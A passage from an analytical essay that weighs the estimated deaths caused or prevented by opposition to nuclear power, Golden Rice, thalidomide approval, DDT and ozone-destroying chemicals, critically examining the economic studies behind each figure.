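Calling Japan's whole shutdown a mistake would still be unfair. Three reactors had just melted down in a country prone to earthquakes, and regulators needed time to check the others. Critics who had accused the industry of complacency were right about Fukushima. The official inquiry called the accident "profoundly manmade". The Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre and faced waves of similar height, but its sea wall was 14.7 metres high, compared with 5.7 metres at Fukushima, and it shut down safely.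 However, a few months of inspections would have done much less harm than the long shutdown that followed. Only 12 reactors were running again by February 2024.

### The reactors nobody built

The largest estimates of harm concern reactors that were never built, so researchers have to guess how many there would have been, where companies would have put them, and what they would have replaced.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after equipment failed and operators made mistakes. On average, people nearby received less radiation than a person normally gets from natural sources in two days. But the American regulator had been issuing about 11 construction permits a year, and after 1979 it issued none until 2012.

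Poberejsky and Gex estimate the accident's effect using a method called synthetic control. They compare the real United States with an imaginary one, made from a weighted average of other countries, with the weights chosen so that the two have similar numbers of reactors before 1979. By 2020 the imaginary country has 284 reactors and the real one has 96, so the accident appears to have prevented about 190 from being built. If those reactors had replaced oil first, then coal, they would have prevented about 1.23 million early deaths between 1979 and 2020.

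The paper's headline figure is higher, at 2.3 million, because the economists also assume that reactors would have become much more powerful. They noticed that inventors filed far fewer patents for obtaining energy from radioactive sources after 1979, and that reactors had been getting more powerful while those patents were plentiful. Extending that relationship gives reactors of about 4,000 megawatts by 2020. The largest reactors ever built produce about 1,700 megawatts, even though some countries never stopped building them, so it is safer to ignore this part of the estimate.

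The 1.23 million figure is shaky too. By the paper's count, the real United States added 41 reactors in the 1970s, while the imaginary one added 67. Much of that difference appeared before the accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident can't have caused all of the later gap. Poberejsky and Gex also left out countries such as Belgium, Spain and Sweden because they had restricted nuclear power as well. That makes sense if those countries were reacting to Three Mile Island, but if some of them slowed down because reactors were expensive, leaving them out makes the imaginary United States build too many reactors.

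The estimated number of deaths also depends on how many deaths correspond to each tonne of carbon dioxide. Poberejsky and Gex assume 40 deaths per million tonnes, based on figures from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Elsewhere in the paper they cite a European study that implies about 24.5 for coal. At that rate, the estimate falls from 1.23 million deaths to about 750,000.

*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) does a similar exercise for the worldwide effect of Chernobyl. It compares the growth in the number of reactors before and after 1986 in the 34 countries that have ever had one. After the accident, the average country added 0.301 fewer reactors a year. Multiplied by 34 countries and 38 years, that is 389 fewer reactors.

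To estimate the effect on health, the economists used satellite measurements of haze over the city nearest to each nuclear plant between 2001 and 2020. The air became cleaner when a plant started up. They converted the change into life expectancy and found that an average plant saves 816,058 years of life. For 389 plants, that is about 318 million life-years. For the United States, they extended the trend from before Chernobyl and estimated that 173 more reactors would have been built, and that their absence led to the loss of 141 million life-years.

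All this assumes that countries would have kept adding reactors at the old rate for 38 years, but some had no reason to. By the early 1990s, French reactors produced about three quarters of the country's electricity, so France had little need for more. And because a reactor takes about seven and a half years to build, many of those that failed to open around 1990 hadn't been started by 1986, so Chernobyl can't have prevented them.

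The calculation also counts each reactor as a whole plant. The 389 are reactors, but the 816,058 life-years are the figure for one plant, which often has several reactors. American plants average about 1.7 reactors. At that ratio, 389 reactors would make about 226 plants, and the worldwide loss would fall from 318 million life-years to about 184 million.

The two papers' estimates for the United States are very different, although both assume similar numbers of unbuilt reactors. If each early death means ten lost years of life, the 1.23 million deaths in the Three Mile Island study amount to about 12 million life-years. The Chernobyl study's figure is more than eleven times as high. One likely reason is that it uses the same benefit per plant everywhere, although American cities have cleaner air than many of the places where plants have opened since 2001.

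Makarin and colleagues warn that their estimate "should not be interpreted literally". They labelled the paper preliminary in July 2024, and no later version seems to have appeared. One can reasonably conclude from both studies that more reactors would have meant cleaner air and longer lives, but the number of lives could be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Who stopped the building?

American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and two in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island. The oil crisis had slowed growth in electricity demand, interest rates had risen, and projects were running far over budget. A group of utilities in Washington State tried to build five plants at once with three different designs, and ended up with what was then the largest municipal bond default in American history. *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) reports that 40% of US reactor cancellations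 between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

Poberejsky and Gex accept this but reply that the cancellations became much more serious after the accident. Before it, companies had abandoned only three reactors that were already under construction. Between 1980 and 1984 they abandoned 32. Both sides can be right, because companies had nearly stopped ordering new reactors by 1979, and the accident contributed to the cancellation of many that they had already started building.

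Activists made reactors slower and more expensive to build through lawsuits, public hearings and pressure on regulators, but their effect is hard to separate from other causes of delay. Lanouette, in *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985*, gives two examples of plants that were completed in the mid-1980s. Shoreham, on Long Island, took 12 years and cost $4.2 billion. Opposition clearly wasted that investment, because local officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan and the plant closed in 1989 without ever operating commercially. Diablo Canyon, in California, took 17 years and cost $5.6 billion. It also faced large protests, but a good part of its delay was necessary because geologists had found an earthquake fault just offshore and engineers had used the wrong drawings when they installed some of the earthquake supports.

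Regulators often changed the rules while a plant was under construction, so builders had to redo finished work. In The Guardian's *Has the Chernobyl disaster affected the number of nuclear plants built?* (2016), the nuclear engineer John Large said that the requirements introduced after Three Mile Island slowed construction more than Chernobyl did. Regulators might have introduced many of these requirements even without protests, since a reactor had just melted down.

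Some of the opposition came from competitors. In the 1960s coal companies, miners' unions and railways formed the National Coal Policy Council, which lobbied against government support for nuclear power. Makarin and colleagues found that American fossil-fuel companies increased their political donations by about 40% relative to other companies in the 1986 election cycle, though the statistical evidence for the increase is weak. The evidence linking donations to votes is stronger. After Chernobyl, members of Congress who received more fossil-fuel money became more likely to vote against nuclear power, especially on close votes. The donations had shown no such effect before the accident.

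Newspapers that depended more on fossil-fuel advertising published more articles against nuclear power after Chernobyl. In Britain, MPs whose campaigns were backed by a mining union increased their anti-nuclear speeches much more than other MPs did. But they didn't talk more about health or clean air in general, which suggests they were protecting coal jobs.

In 1970 the head of the oil company Atlantic Richfield gave $200,000 to Friends of the Earth, which strongly opposed nuclear power. That doesn't mean the campaigners were insincere, but it makes it harder to separate the influence of environmentalists from that of fossil-fuel interests.

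France also had large anti-nuclear protests in the 1970s, but its state-owned utility kept building with strong government support. Italy, by contrast, closed its existing plants and prohibited new ones after a referendum in 1987, the year after Chernobyl. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls this the most direct case of an accident turning a country against nuclear power. Protest seems to have mattered most where projects were already in financial trouble or an accident had just frightened voters. Nobody has worked out what share of the unbuilt reactors to blame on activists, and the studies of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl measure only the effects of the accidents.

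### Accidents and weapons

Neither study subtracts the harm that extra reactors might have done. Makarin and colleagues say they can't estimate it because meltdowns are so rare. A rough calculation suggests it wouldn't change the answer much. If the 389 missing reactors had opened steadily over 38 years, they would have run for a combined 7,400 years or so. The world's reactors have run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years, with two accidents at the highest level of severity, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, the missing reactors would have caused slightly less than one more such accident. If it killed 60,000 people and each lost 20 years of life, the toll would be 1.2 million life-years, about a tenth of the 12 million in the lower estimate for the United States alone.

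A full comparison would also include the money lost and the people displaced in a major accident. The Japanese government put the cost of dealing with Fukushima at 21.5 trillion yen, or about $166 billion in 2024 money, and around 170,000 people had to leave their homes.

Campaigners may also have made the remaining reactors safer. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* argues that the American industry owed whatever safety culture it had to the protest movements. To oppose a plant credibly, activists had to learn enough engineering to find its faults and enough law to challenge the regulator. American reactors produced about 60% of their potential output until 1985 and about 90% by 2000, so tighter standards at least didn't stop them from running well.

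On the other hand, discouraging new reactors kept old ones in use. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, the average age of reactors in democracies rose by almost four years relative to those elsewhere. Engineers estimate that a typical reactor from the 1970s would suffer core damage about 1,000 times in 100 million years of operation, compared with 3 to 60 times for the newest designs. Campaigners who wanted fewer meltdowns may therefore have reduced the number of reactors but made the average one riskier.

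The risk that nuclear power helps countries build weapons is harder to include in the calculation. The technology that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, and used fuel contains plutonium, which can be extracted for weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Governments have tried to contain this danger with treaties and inspections. Even so, a world with many more reactors might have had more nuclear-armed countries, and a nuclear war could kill more people than decades of coal pollution.

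The weapons risk depends on where the reactors would have been built. By the Chernobyl study's extrapolation, 213 of the 389 missing reactors would have been in the United States and Britain, which already had nuclear weapons. Building those reactors would have done little to spread nuclear weapons, except perhaps by encouraging exports. The risk is a much stronger reason not to sell reactors to unstable or hostile governments than not to build them in countries that already have nuclear weapons.

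Germany's decision to close working reactors before its coal plants almost certainly caused more deaths than it prevented. The decline in reactor construction probably did too, but nobody knows by how much, and activists were responsible for only part of the decline.

### What could campaigners have known?

One of Aaronson's readers objected that most activists in the 1970s and 1980s must have thought oil was about to run out anyway, and that they couldn't have foreseen the consequences with the information they had. The objection has some merit. Scientists already suspected that carbon dioxide would warm the planet, but few voters had heard about this. The study that did most to show how many Americans were dying from ordinary levels of fine soot wasn't published until 1993.

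But people did know that coal was dirty, and some foresaw that it would replace nuclear power. Hours after the accident at Three Mile Island began, the chief environmentalist at a New England utility predicted that "it's going to be coal city" from then on, according to Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Amory Lovins, one of the best-known American critics of nuclear power, proposed in 1976 that the country rely on efficiency and renewable energy, using coal temporarily during the transition. Solar panels were then far too expensive to replace power stations, and the country kept relying on coal for decades.

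Aaronson mainly objected to the certainty of anti-nuclear activists. He said he had never read of one with a "smidgen of doubt". This is unfair to the movement as a whole, which included engineers who raised specific and sometimes correct objections to particular plants. The criticism better fits people who compared nuclear power with a perfectly safe source of electricity, when the realistic alternative was a coal plant.

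### The return to nuclear power

Governments have become much keener on nuclear power since 2025. In May of that year, Donald Trump signed four executive orders to speed up the licensing and testing of reactors. SAN's *40 years after Chernobyl, the US pushes nuclear power once again* (2026) reports that he called for 300 gigawatts of new nuclear power by 2050, about three times what American reactors can produce now. Also in May 2025, Belgium's parliament repealed its law phasing out nuclear power. At a summit in Paris in March 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said she was concerned that nuclear power's share of European electricity was falling. Energy Monitor (2026) reports that by April 2026, 33 countries had backed a declaration, first made at the 2023 climate talks, to triple the world's nuclear capacity.

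Climate change is only one reason for the renewed interest in nuclear power. In *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again*, Isachenkov (2026) links the latest interest to the war in Iran, which reminded governments how much they depend on imported fuel. Technology companies also want steady power for their data centers, and Microsoft has agreed to support restarting the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which closed in 2019 although its license ran until 2034. Activists had little to do with that closure. Physics Today attributes the recent decline of American nuclear power partly to cheap natural gas and weak growth in demand for electricity.

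Some opponents of nuclear power have not changed their position. Taiwan closed its last reactor in 2025, as its government had promised. Lovering's *When Power Becomes a Liability* traces this to the 1980s and 1990s, when opposing nuclear power became a way to oppose the authoritarian government that had built the plants. *Position on nuclear energy* (2026), by CAN EECCA, a network of climate groups in Eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia, still describes new plants as highly risky and uneconomic. It adds that the network's opposition does not imply support for fossil fuels.

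The cost objection has grown stronger over time. Two reactors in Georgia, the first new ones in the United States in decades, had a budget of $14 billion, which rose to $23 billion and then well beyond that. China, by contrast, has recently built reactors in four to six years for about $2 billion each. Weibezahn, Steigerwald and Aghahosseini (2026) point out that the public increasingly carries the financial risk of new plants, through taxes or electricity bills.

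Opponents today also have a better alternative than their predecessors did. Wind and solar power are about as safe as nuclear power and have become cheap. Rejecting a new reactor now does much less harm if a country builds wind and solar farms instead, with enough storage or other backup for a reliable supply. People will still die from air pollution if the country keeps a coal plant open instead, as Germany did.

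## What did opposition to new crops, medicines and pesticides cost or save?

Closing nuclear plants did the most harm where people burned coal instead. The harm from restricting a crop, medicine or pesticide also depends on what people use in its place, and on whether the product would have worked as well as its supporters hoped. Researchers still disagree about both in the case of Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop meant to save children's sight and lives.

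### Golden Rice

Vitamin A deficiency can blind children, and it weakens their immune systems, which makes them more likely to die of measles or diarrhoea. The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines cites World Health Organization figures that up to 500,000 children go blind from the deficiency each year and that half of them die within 12 months. Those figures go back to the 1990s, and the toll has fallen a great deal since.

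Vitamin A deficiency is common where families live mostly on rice. The body makes the vitamin from beta-carotene, which rice plants produce in their leaves but not in their grain. In the 1990s Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer inserted genes that made the grain produce it too, which turned the rice yellow. Their version contained only 1.6 micrograms of carotenoids (beta-carotene and related pigments) per gram, according to *From disagreements to dialogue*. The Swiss company Syngenta later helped create a version with up to 37 micrograms per gram, and agreed to free licences for farmers in poorer countries who earned less than $10,000 a year. Greenpeace still saw the project as a ploy to win acceptance for other modified crops.

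The best-known estimate of the harm from delaying Golden Rice comes from Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*. India was losing about 2.3 million years of healthy life annually to vitamin A deficiency. Wesseler and Zilberman used a pessimistic forecast in which Golden Rice would save about 204,000 of those years, or 9%. Discounting later years by 3% a year, they estimated that a launch in 2012 instead of 2002 would lose 1.42 million life-years. Some of that loss falls after 2012 because farmers would have taken up the seed gradually in either case.

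They also calculated how much the Indian government must have feared the rice to make waiting worthwhile. A government that expects to learn more may sensibly wait even if the known benefits exceed the known costs. The smallest fear that justifies waiting is

G = V × [μ + (1 − q)h]/(μ + h)

where V is the value of the rice after the known costs, μ the discount rate, q the chance that the fear proves unfounded, and h the yearly rate at which an answer might arrive. With V at $2.76 billion, μ at about 0.03, q at 0.5 and h at 0.1, G is $1.7 billion, which is 85 times the cost of introducing the rice. Wesseler and Zilberman call this the economic power of the opposition. But they infer the fear from the delay. If the rice was late because it wasn't ready, the formula would give the same answer.

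### Was the rice ready?

Golden Rice certainly wasn't ready in 2002. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*, the anthropologist Glenn Stone said that as late as 2016 the rice was doing poorly in Philippine test plots and nobody had submitted it for approval there. Activists had destroyed a test plot in 2013, but it was one small plot among many. Stone, who had argued that the rice deserved a chance, found little evidence that campaigners were to blame for the delay.

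Indian breeders had worse trouble when they bred the Golden Rice genes into Swarna, a popular Indian variety. *Molecular and Functional Characterization of GR2-R1 Event Based Backcross Derived Lines* (Bollinedi, Gopala Krishnan and colleagues, 2017) reports that plants with two copies of the genes grew to 47 centimetres instead of 91 and yielded about 64% less grain. The inserted genes had landed in the middle of one of the plant's own genes, which helps to move a growth hormone around. No farmer would have planted this rice, even if Greenpeace had not opposed it.

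Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that they had taken the 2002 date from the expectations of experienced breeders, and that regulation had caused many of the later problems. Regulators approve each gene insertion separately, which made it very expensive to test several at once, so developers tested them one after another. Syngenta had supplied six insertions. One stunted the plants in India, and the Philippines eventually approved a different one. With cheaper approval, breeders might have dropped the bad insertion years earlier. The science writer Ed Regis also blames regulation more than campaigners, according to ISAAA's *'Oppressively burdensome' Gov't Regulations Impede Longed-for Approval of Golden Rice* (2019), but he thinks irrational fear of modified crops shaped the rules. Campaigners may therefore have delayed the rice indirectly, but nobody can separate that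 delay from the delay caused by failures in the field.

### The Philippine ruling

The delay since 2017 is easier to explain. According to the Philippine Court of Appeals, the developers applied for field trials that February, and Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a Philippine farmers' network, protested to the regulator in April. Regulators approved the rice as food in 2019, and in July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to allow commercial planting. Farmers had harvested about 100 tonnes, according to *Processes for regulating genetically modified and gene edited plants*, when the courts stopped them.

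On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit after a challenge by 14 opponents. It held that conflicting scientific views created "potentially severe and grave threats" to people and the environment, and wanted proof of safety before planting resumed, according to TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*. The court applied the strong precautionary principle that Cass Sunstein criticised, giving no similar weight to the danger of going without the rice. Food regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had all found the rice safe.

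PhilRice, the state institute that helped develop the rice, asked the Supreme Court to overturn the decision. The appeal was still pending in April 2026, when ANU's *Opening pathways to transformative change* (2026) reported that the ruling had halted a programme in seven provinces. The same month, the Philippines approved commercial planting of a different modified rice, high in iron and zinc, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026).

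### How many children?

Abi Olvera's *Golden Rice Delay Dashboard* (2026) estimates that the delay of Golden Rice led to about 106,000 child deaths in eleven countries from 2006 to 2024, within a range of 71,000 to 141,000. Three quarters of the deaths were in India. The estimate excludes children already protected by vitamin A capsules. Olvera uses the amount of beta-carotene that researchers found in rice grown in Philippine and Bangladeshi fields, about 6.3 micrograms per gram, and subtracts losses in storage and cooking. On these figures, Golden Rice would give an Indian child 19% of the daily vitamin A requirement.

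Even this estimate is probably too high. Olvera assumes that 65% of the beta-carotene survives storage, but lists a study in which about 13% was left after ten weeks. Using 13% in the same formula reduces the toll to about 40,000. In the model, Golden Rice would also have prevented about 10,300 deaths in 2021, which is 60% of the roughly 17,000 deaths worldwide that the Global Burden of Disease study attributed to vitamin A deficiency that year. A food that supplies a fifth of what a child needs is very unlikely to have prevented that many.

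Other published figures are much less reliable. Lomborg, in *The Costs of Opposing GM Foods*, writes that eight million children died of vitamin A deficiency during 12 years of delay. That figure counts every child who died of the deficiency, including those whom golden rice would not have reached or saved. Glover, Kim and Stone (2020), in *Golden Rice and technology adoption theory*, point out that many of the poorest families don't grow rice, or are unlikely to plant the varieties that carry the new genes.

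The main substitute for Golden Rice is vitamin A capsules, which reach about 75% of targeted children worldwide but only about 60% in India. The Philippines is the clearest case of obstruction by campaigners and judges, but few lives were at stake there. The country has greatly reduced vitamin A deficiency without Golden Rice, and Olvera estimates that the rice could now save about 130 Filipino children a year if it replaced all the rice grown in the country. Nobody has shown that keeping Golden Rice out of fields prevented any illness. The opposition probably led to deaths and prevented none, but the number of deaths could be anywhere from a few thousand to tens of thousands.

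### Zambia's maize

Zambia's refusal of American maize in 2002 looked far more dangerous at the time, because drought had left well over two million Zambians short of food. The United States offered grain that included genetically modified varieties, which Americans had been eating since the 1990s. President Levy Mwanawasa called it poison and turned it down. His government also worried that farmers would plant some of the grain and that European customers would then stop buying Zambian crops.

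Zimbabwe and Mozambique had the same worry but accepted the maize once it was milled, because milled maize can't be planted. Zambia refused even milled maize. The World Food Programme had to remove maize that was already in the country and look for unmodified food elsewhere. It found enough to prevent the mass starvation many people had predicted, and the next harvest was good. Some Zambians surely went hungry for longer than they had to, but there is no reliable count of deaths. Since milling would have protected exports, the complete refusal gained Zambia almost nothing.

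### Thalidomide

In September 1960 the American company William S. Merrell asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve thalidomide, a sedative on sale in West Germany since 1957. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. Unless she objected within 60 days, Merrell could start selling the drug. Kelsey thought the evidence was poor and told the company its application was incomplete. Each time Merrell sent more information, she found it inadequate, and the 60 days began again.

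In February 1961 Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing thalidomide for the US Food and Drug Administration, read a letter in the British Medical Journal from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage while taking it. She asked Merrell, the company seeking US approval, to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy, which it couldn't do. That November the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to babies with missing or shortened limbs, and its German manufacturer, Grünenthal, withdrew it.

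Around 10,000 babies worldwide had such defects, roughly half of them in West Germany, and many died in infancy. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where Merrell had given trial tablets to more than 1,000 doctors. At the West German rate per head of population, the United States would have had about 16,000. But Americans could have bought the drug for only about a year before Lenz's warning, compared with four years in West Germany, so several thousand is a safer guess. Patients lost little by waiting because they could take barbiturates instead, although these were much more dangerous in an overdose.

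Frances Kelsey didn't know that thalidomide caused birth defects when she held up its approval in the United States. She was right to insist on answers about its safety, but she was very lucky that the drug she held up turned out to be so harmful.

### The drug lag

Congress responded with a stricter law in October 1962. Companies now had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and they could no longer start selling it just because the FDA had failed to object in time. The effectiveness requirement would have made no difference with thalidomide, because the drug did work as a sedative and Kelsey had stopped it under the old law.

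The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 what the law had cost. He used figures from before 1962 to predict that, given the size of the market, companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year without it. They actually introduced an average of 16. Peltzman found little sign that the missing drugs were mostly useless, and compared the net loss to a tax of 5 to 10% on medicines.

The law probably explains only part of that fall. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, which had looser rules. Peltzman also seems to have underrated the problem the law was meant to solve. When the FDA reviewed 3,443 products it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it judged 1,051 ineffective.

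The pharmacologist William Wardell popularized the term "drug lag" in the 1970s by listing medicines that had reached Britain years before the United States. He estimated that one of them, the heart drug practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But its side effects were discovered in British patients, some of whom suffered damage to their eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Similar drugs without this defect did save lives. British patients benefited sooner than Americans, because the FDA did not approve one for heart attack survivors until 1981.

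Dale Gieringer (1985) estimated that American delays in approving drugs caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths a decade, while the FDA's extra caution, compared with other countries, saved 5,000 to 10,000 lives. *If Anyone Builds It* gives no figures for its view that the FDA kills more people than it saves, but Gieringer's estimates would support it. They rest on a small number of important drugs, so they could easily be wrong by a wide margin.

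A 1992 law let companies pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, which gave economists something better to measure. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 life-years, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that later proved unsafe. Estimates of the harm vary a lot, though. David Graham and colleagues (2005) attributed between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease to one painkiller, Vioxx, which the FDA approved in 1999. Reviews sped up even though the 1992 law kept the requirement for proof, so part of the drug lag came from a shortage of staff, and the FDA could reduce it without lowering its standards.

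### Infecting volunteers

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate some participants and wait to see who catches the disease. Pfizer enrolled about 44,000 people in its Covid-19 trial and waited from July to November 2020 for 170 of them to fall ill. In a human challenge trial, researchers infect volunteers deliberately, so they need far fewer people and much less time. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* counts at least 60 such trials between 1970 and 2018, and suggests that challenge trials for Covid-19 might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives.

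Tens of thousands of people volunteered for Covid-19 challenge trials, but nobody ran one until 2021, after regulators had authorised several vaccines. British researchers then gave the virus to 36 healthy young adults, and none became seriously ill.

The lost month is a guess. Researchers would first have had to grow the virus to medical standards and find a suitable dose, and regulators would still have wanted safety data from thousands of vaccinated people. Factories could not make nearly enough vaccine in the first months anyway. In 2020 there was no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became very ill, and a death might have put people off the vaccine. AI Impacts notes that opponents of challenge trials often bring up the Tuskegee study, in which American government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated and deceived them about it. That study is a strong argument for requiring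 informed consent, which the Covid-19 volunteers wanted to give.

### Why deaths from delay are hard to see

Doctors could trace each thalidomide baby's injuries to tablets the mother had taken. Newspapers printed photographs of the babies, and President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal. Nobody can name the Americans who died because beta-blockers, the family of drugs that includes practolol, arrived late. Their families didn't know that a drug might have prevented the heart attacks.

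AI Impacts points out that officials can expect blame for approving a harmful drug but not for rejecting a good one. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, said in 1974 that he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug, but that hearings about drugs it had approved were too frequent to count.

The harm from a bad drug can be as hard to spot as the harm from delaying a good one. Vioxx stayed on the market for five years, partly because it caused heart attacks, which are common anyway. Doctors noticed the harm from thalidomide sooner because babies are rarely born without limbs. Deaths from delay become visible when patients know about drugs they can't get. In October 1988, people with AIDS and their supporters protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand experimental drugs, and the agency sped up access.

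### DDT

A character in Michael Crichton's novel *State of Fear* (2004) says that banning the insecticide DDT caused more than 50 million needless deaths. DDT did save many lives. Health workers sprayed it on the inside walls of houses, where it killed the mosquitoes that carry malaria. In Sri Lanka, annual malaria cases fell from nearly three million in 1946 to fewer than 20 in 1963. Farmers also sprayed DDT on crops, in much larger quantities. The chemical built up in the bodies of animals and thinned the eggshells of birds of prey.

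In June 1972 William Ruckelshaus, head of the Environmental Protection Agency, banned nearly all remaining uses of DDT in the United States. He made an exception for public health, and American factories could still export DDT. The country had eliminated malaria about 20 years earlier.

Crichton's character is wrong about this ban, which did not apply to other countries. The Stockholm Convention of 2001, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, still lets governments use DDT against insects that spread disease. The World Health Organization gave up on eradicating malaria worldwide in 1969, three years before the American ban, and had never seriously tried in most of tropical Africa. Sri Lanka stopped routine spraying in 1964 because malaria had almost disappeared, and more than half a million people caught it in the epidemic that followed. Spraying worked less well when it resumed, because mosquitoes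 were becoming resistant. India kept using DDT and still recorded more than six million malaria cases in 1976.

A weaker version of the claim is partly true. Many aid donors became reluctant to pay for DDT even where it was legal. South Africa replaced it in 1996 with another type of insecticide, partly for environmental reasons, and a mosquito that resisted the replacement soon returned. In 2000 the country had more than 60,000 cases of malaria and over 400 deaths. It brought DDT back that year and introduced a better medicine soon afterwards, and cases fell sharply. Nobody has a credible estimate of how many people died in other countries because of similar decisions.

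Restricting the use of DDT on farms may have helped malaria control, since spraying fields breeds resistant mosquitoes. The clearest benefit was to wildlife. The United States outside Alaska had just over 400 known nesting pairs of bald eagles in 1963 and nearly 10,000 by 2007, though laws against shooting them and protection of their habitat also helped. The restrictions may also have benefited people. Barbara Cohn and colleagues (2015) found that women whose mothers had the most DDT in their blood around the time of birth were nearly four times as likely to develop breast cancer by their early fifties, although the study was fairly small. However, many cotton growers switched to organophosphates, which break down faster than DDT but are much more likely to poison the people who spray them.

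Ruckelshaus's ban probably did more good than harm, because it stopped farmers from spraying DDT on crops and left health workers free to use it. Most of the preventable malaria deaths happened later in other countries, when governments and donors avoided DDT even though the rules allowed it.

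## Did bans on ozone-destroying chemicals, leaded petrol and asbestos reduce harm?

Government restrictions on ozone-destroying chemicals, leaded petrol and asbestos went further than the American ban on DDT. The first two deserve their reputation as successes, though the lead ban came decades late. People usually count the asbestos ban as a success too, but the case for the American one is weaker because companies had almost stopped using asbestos by the time it came.

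### How the ozone treaty worked

In 1928 Thomas Midgley, an engineer working for General Motors, helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as coolants for refrigerators. The older coolants were poisonous or flammable, and CFCs were neither. Manufacturers later used CFCs in aerosol sprays and insulating foam, and to clean circuit boards.

CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason they survive long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light knocks chlorine atoms off them. Each chlorine atom can then destroy ozone in two steps:

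Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the reaction unchanged and can react again, so one atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Over Antarctica, winter ice clouds release extra chlorine from compounds that normally hold it, and when sunlight returns each spring, it sets off rapid ozone destruction. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts.

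Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the theory that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone in 1974. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but other uses of CFCs kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over one Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, just before researchers announced measurements that firmly linked the ozone loss to chlorine.

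The treaty's first version only required richer countries to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level, then halve it by the end of the century. As the evidence improved, governments agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. The World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch* describes how a Multilateral Fund, created in 1990, pays factories in poorer countries to switch, through projects run by UN agencies and the World Bank. Every country eventually joined the treaty. Members had agreed not to trade CFCs with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out would have lost most of its customers and suppliers.

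### How many deaths did it prevent?

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates that the Montreal Protocol will prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer, 2.3 million skin cancer deaths and 63 million cataracts among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. According to UCAR, a consortium of American universities that study the atmosphere, the 1987 version would have prevented only 1.0 million of those deaths, and ozone loss would still have run out of control. The later amendments therefore account for more than half of the prevented deaths.

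These figures compare the treaty with a world in which nobody ever restricts CFCs. In that world, ultraviolet radiation triples by 2080, and one of the researchers told CTV News that the health calculations start to break down after that. Governments would surely have acted before then, and people would have stayed out of the sun. A 1997 study for the Canadian government, which only ran to 2060, estimated that the treaty would prevent about 333,500 deaths worldwide, a seventh of the EPA's figure for the United States alone.

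Even by the lower figure, the treaty was well worth its cost. The Canadian study put the worldwide cost at $235 billion, or about $700,000 for each death prevented. American officials routinely value a life at more than ten times that amount. The calculation also leaves out the cataracts and the damage to crops and fisheries that the treaty prevented.

One year's ozone hole can't show whether the treaty is working. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, while the 2025 hole was among the smallest since 1992. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) attributes the difference to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds around Antarctica. If ozone-destroying chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak, the 2026 hole could have been one to two million square miles larger, or about 10 to 20%. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term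 recovery trend* (2025) gives 2066 as the expected date of recovery over Antarctica. Even a complete ban works slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades.

### Cheating, loopholes and substitutes

The ban was not perfect. By 2010 governments were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, which manufacturers had mainly used to make foam. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that since 2012 the amount in the air had been falling only half as fast as before. Old refrigerators and buildings leak CFC-11 at a fairly predictable rate, so somebody was probably making more. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency then found foam factories in China whose managers admitted using CFC-11.

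Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) used readings from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, along with models of the wind, to trace at least 40 to 60% of the extra emissions to eastern China, mostly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government stepped up inspections, and by 2019 the region's emissions were back to their earlier level. The cheating went on for about six years before anyone published evidence of it. Scientists never located the rest of the increase, partly because much of the world has no monitoring station nearby.

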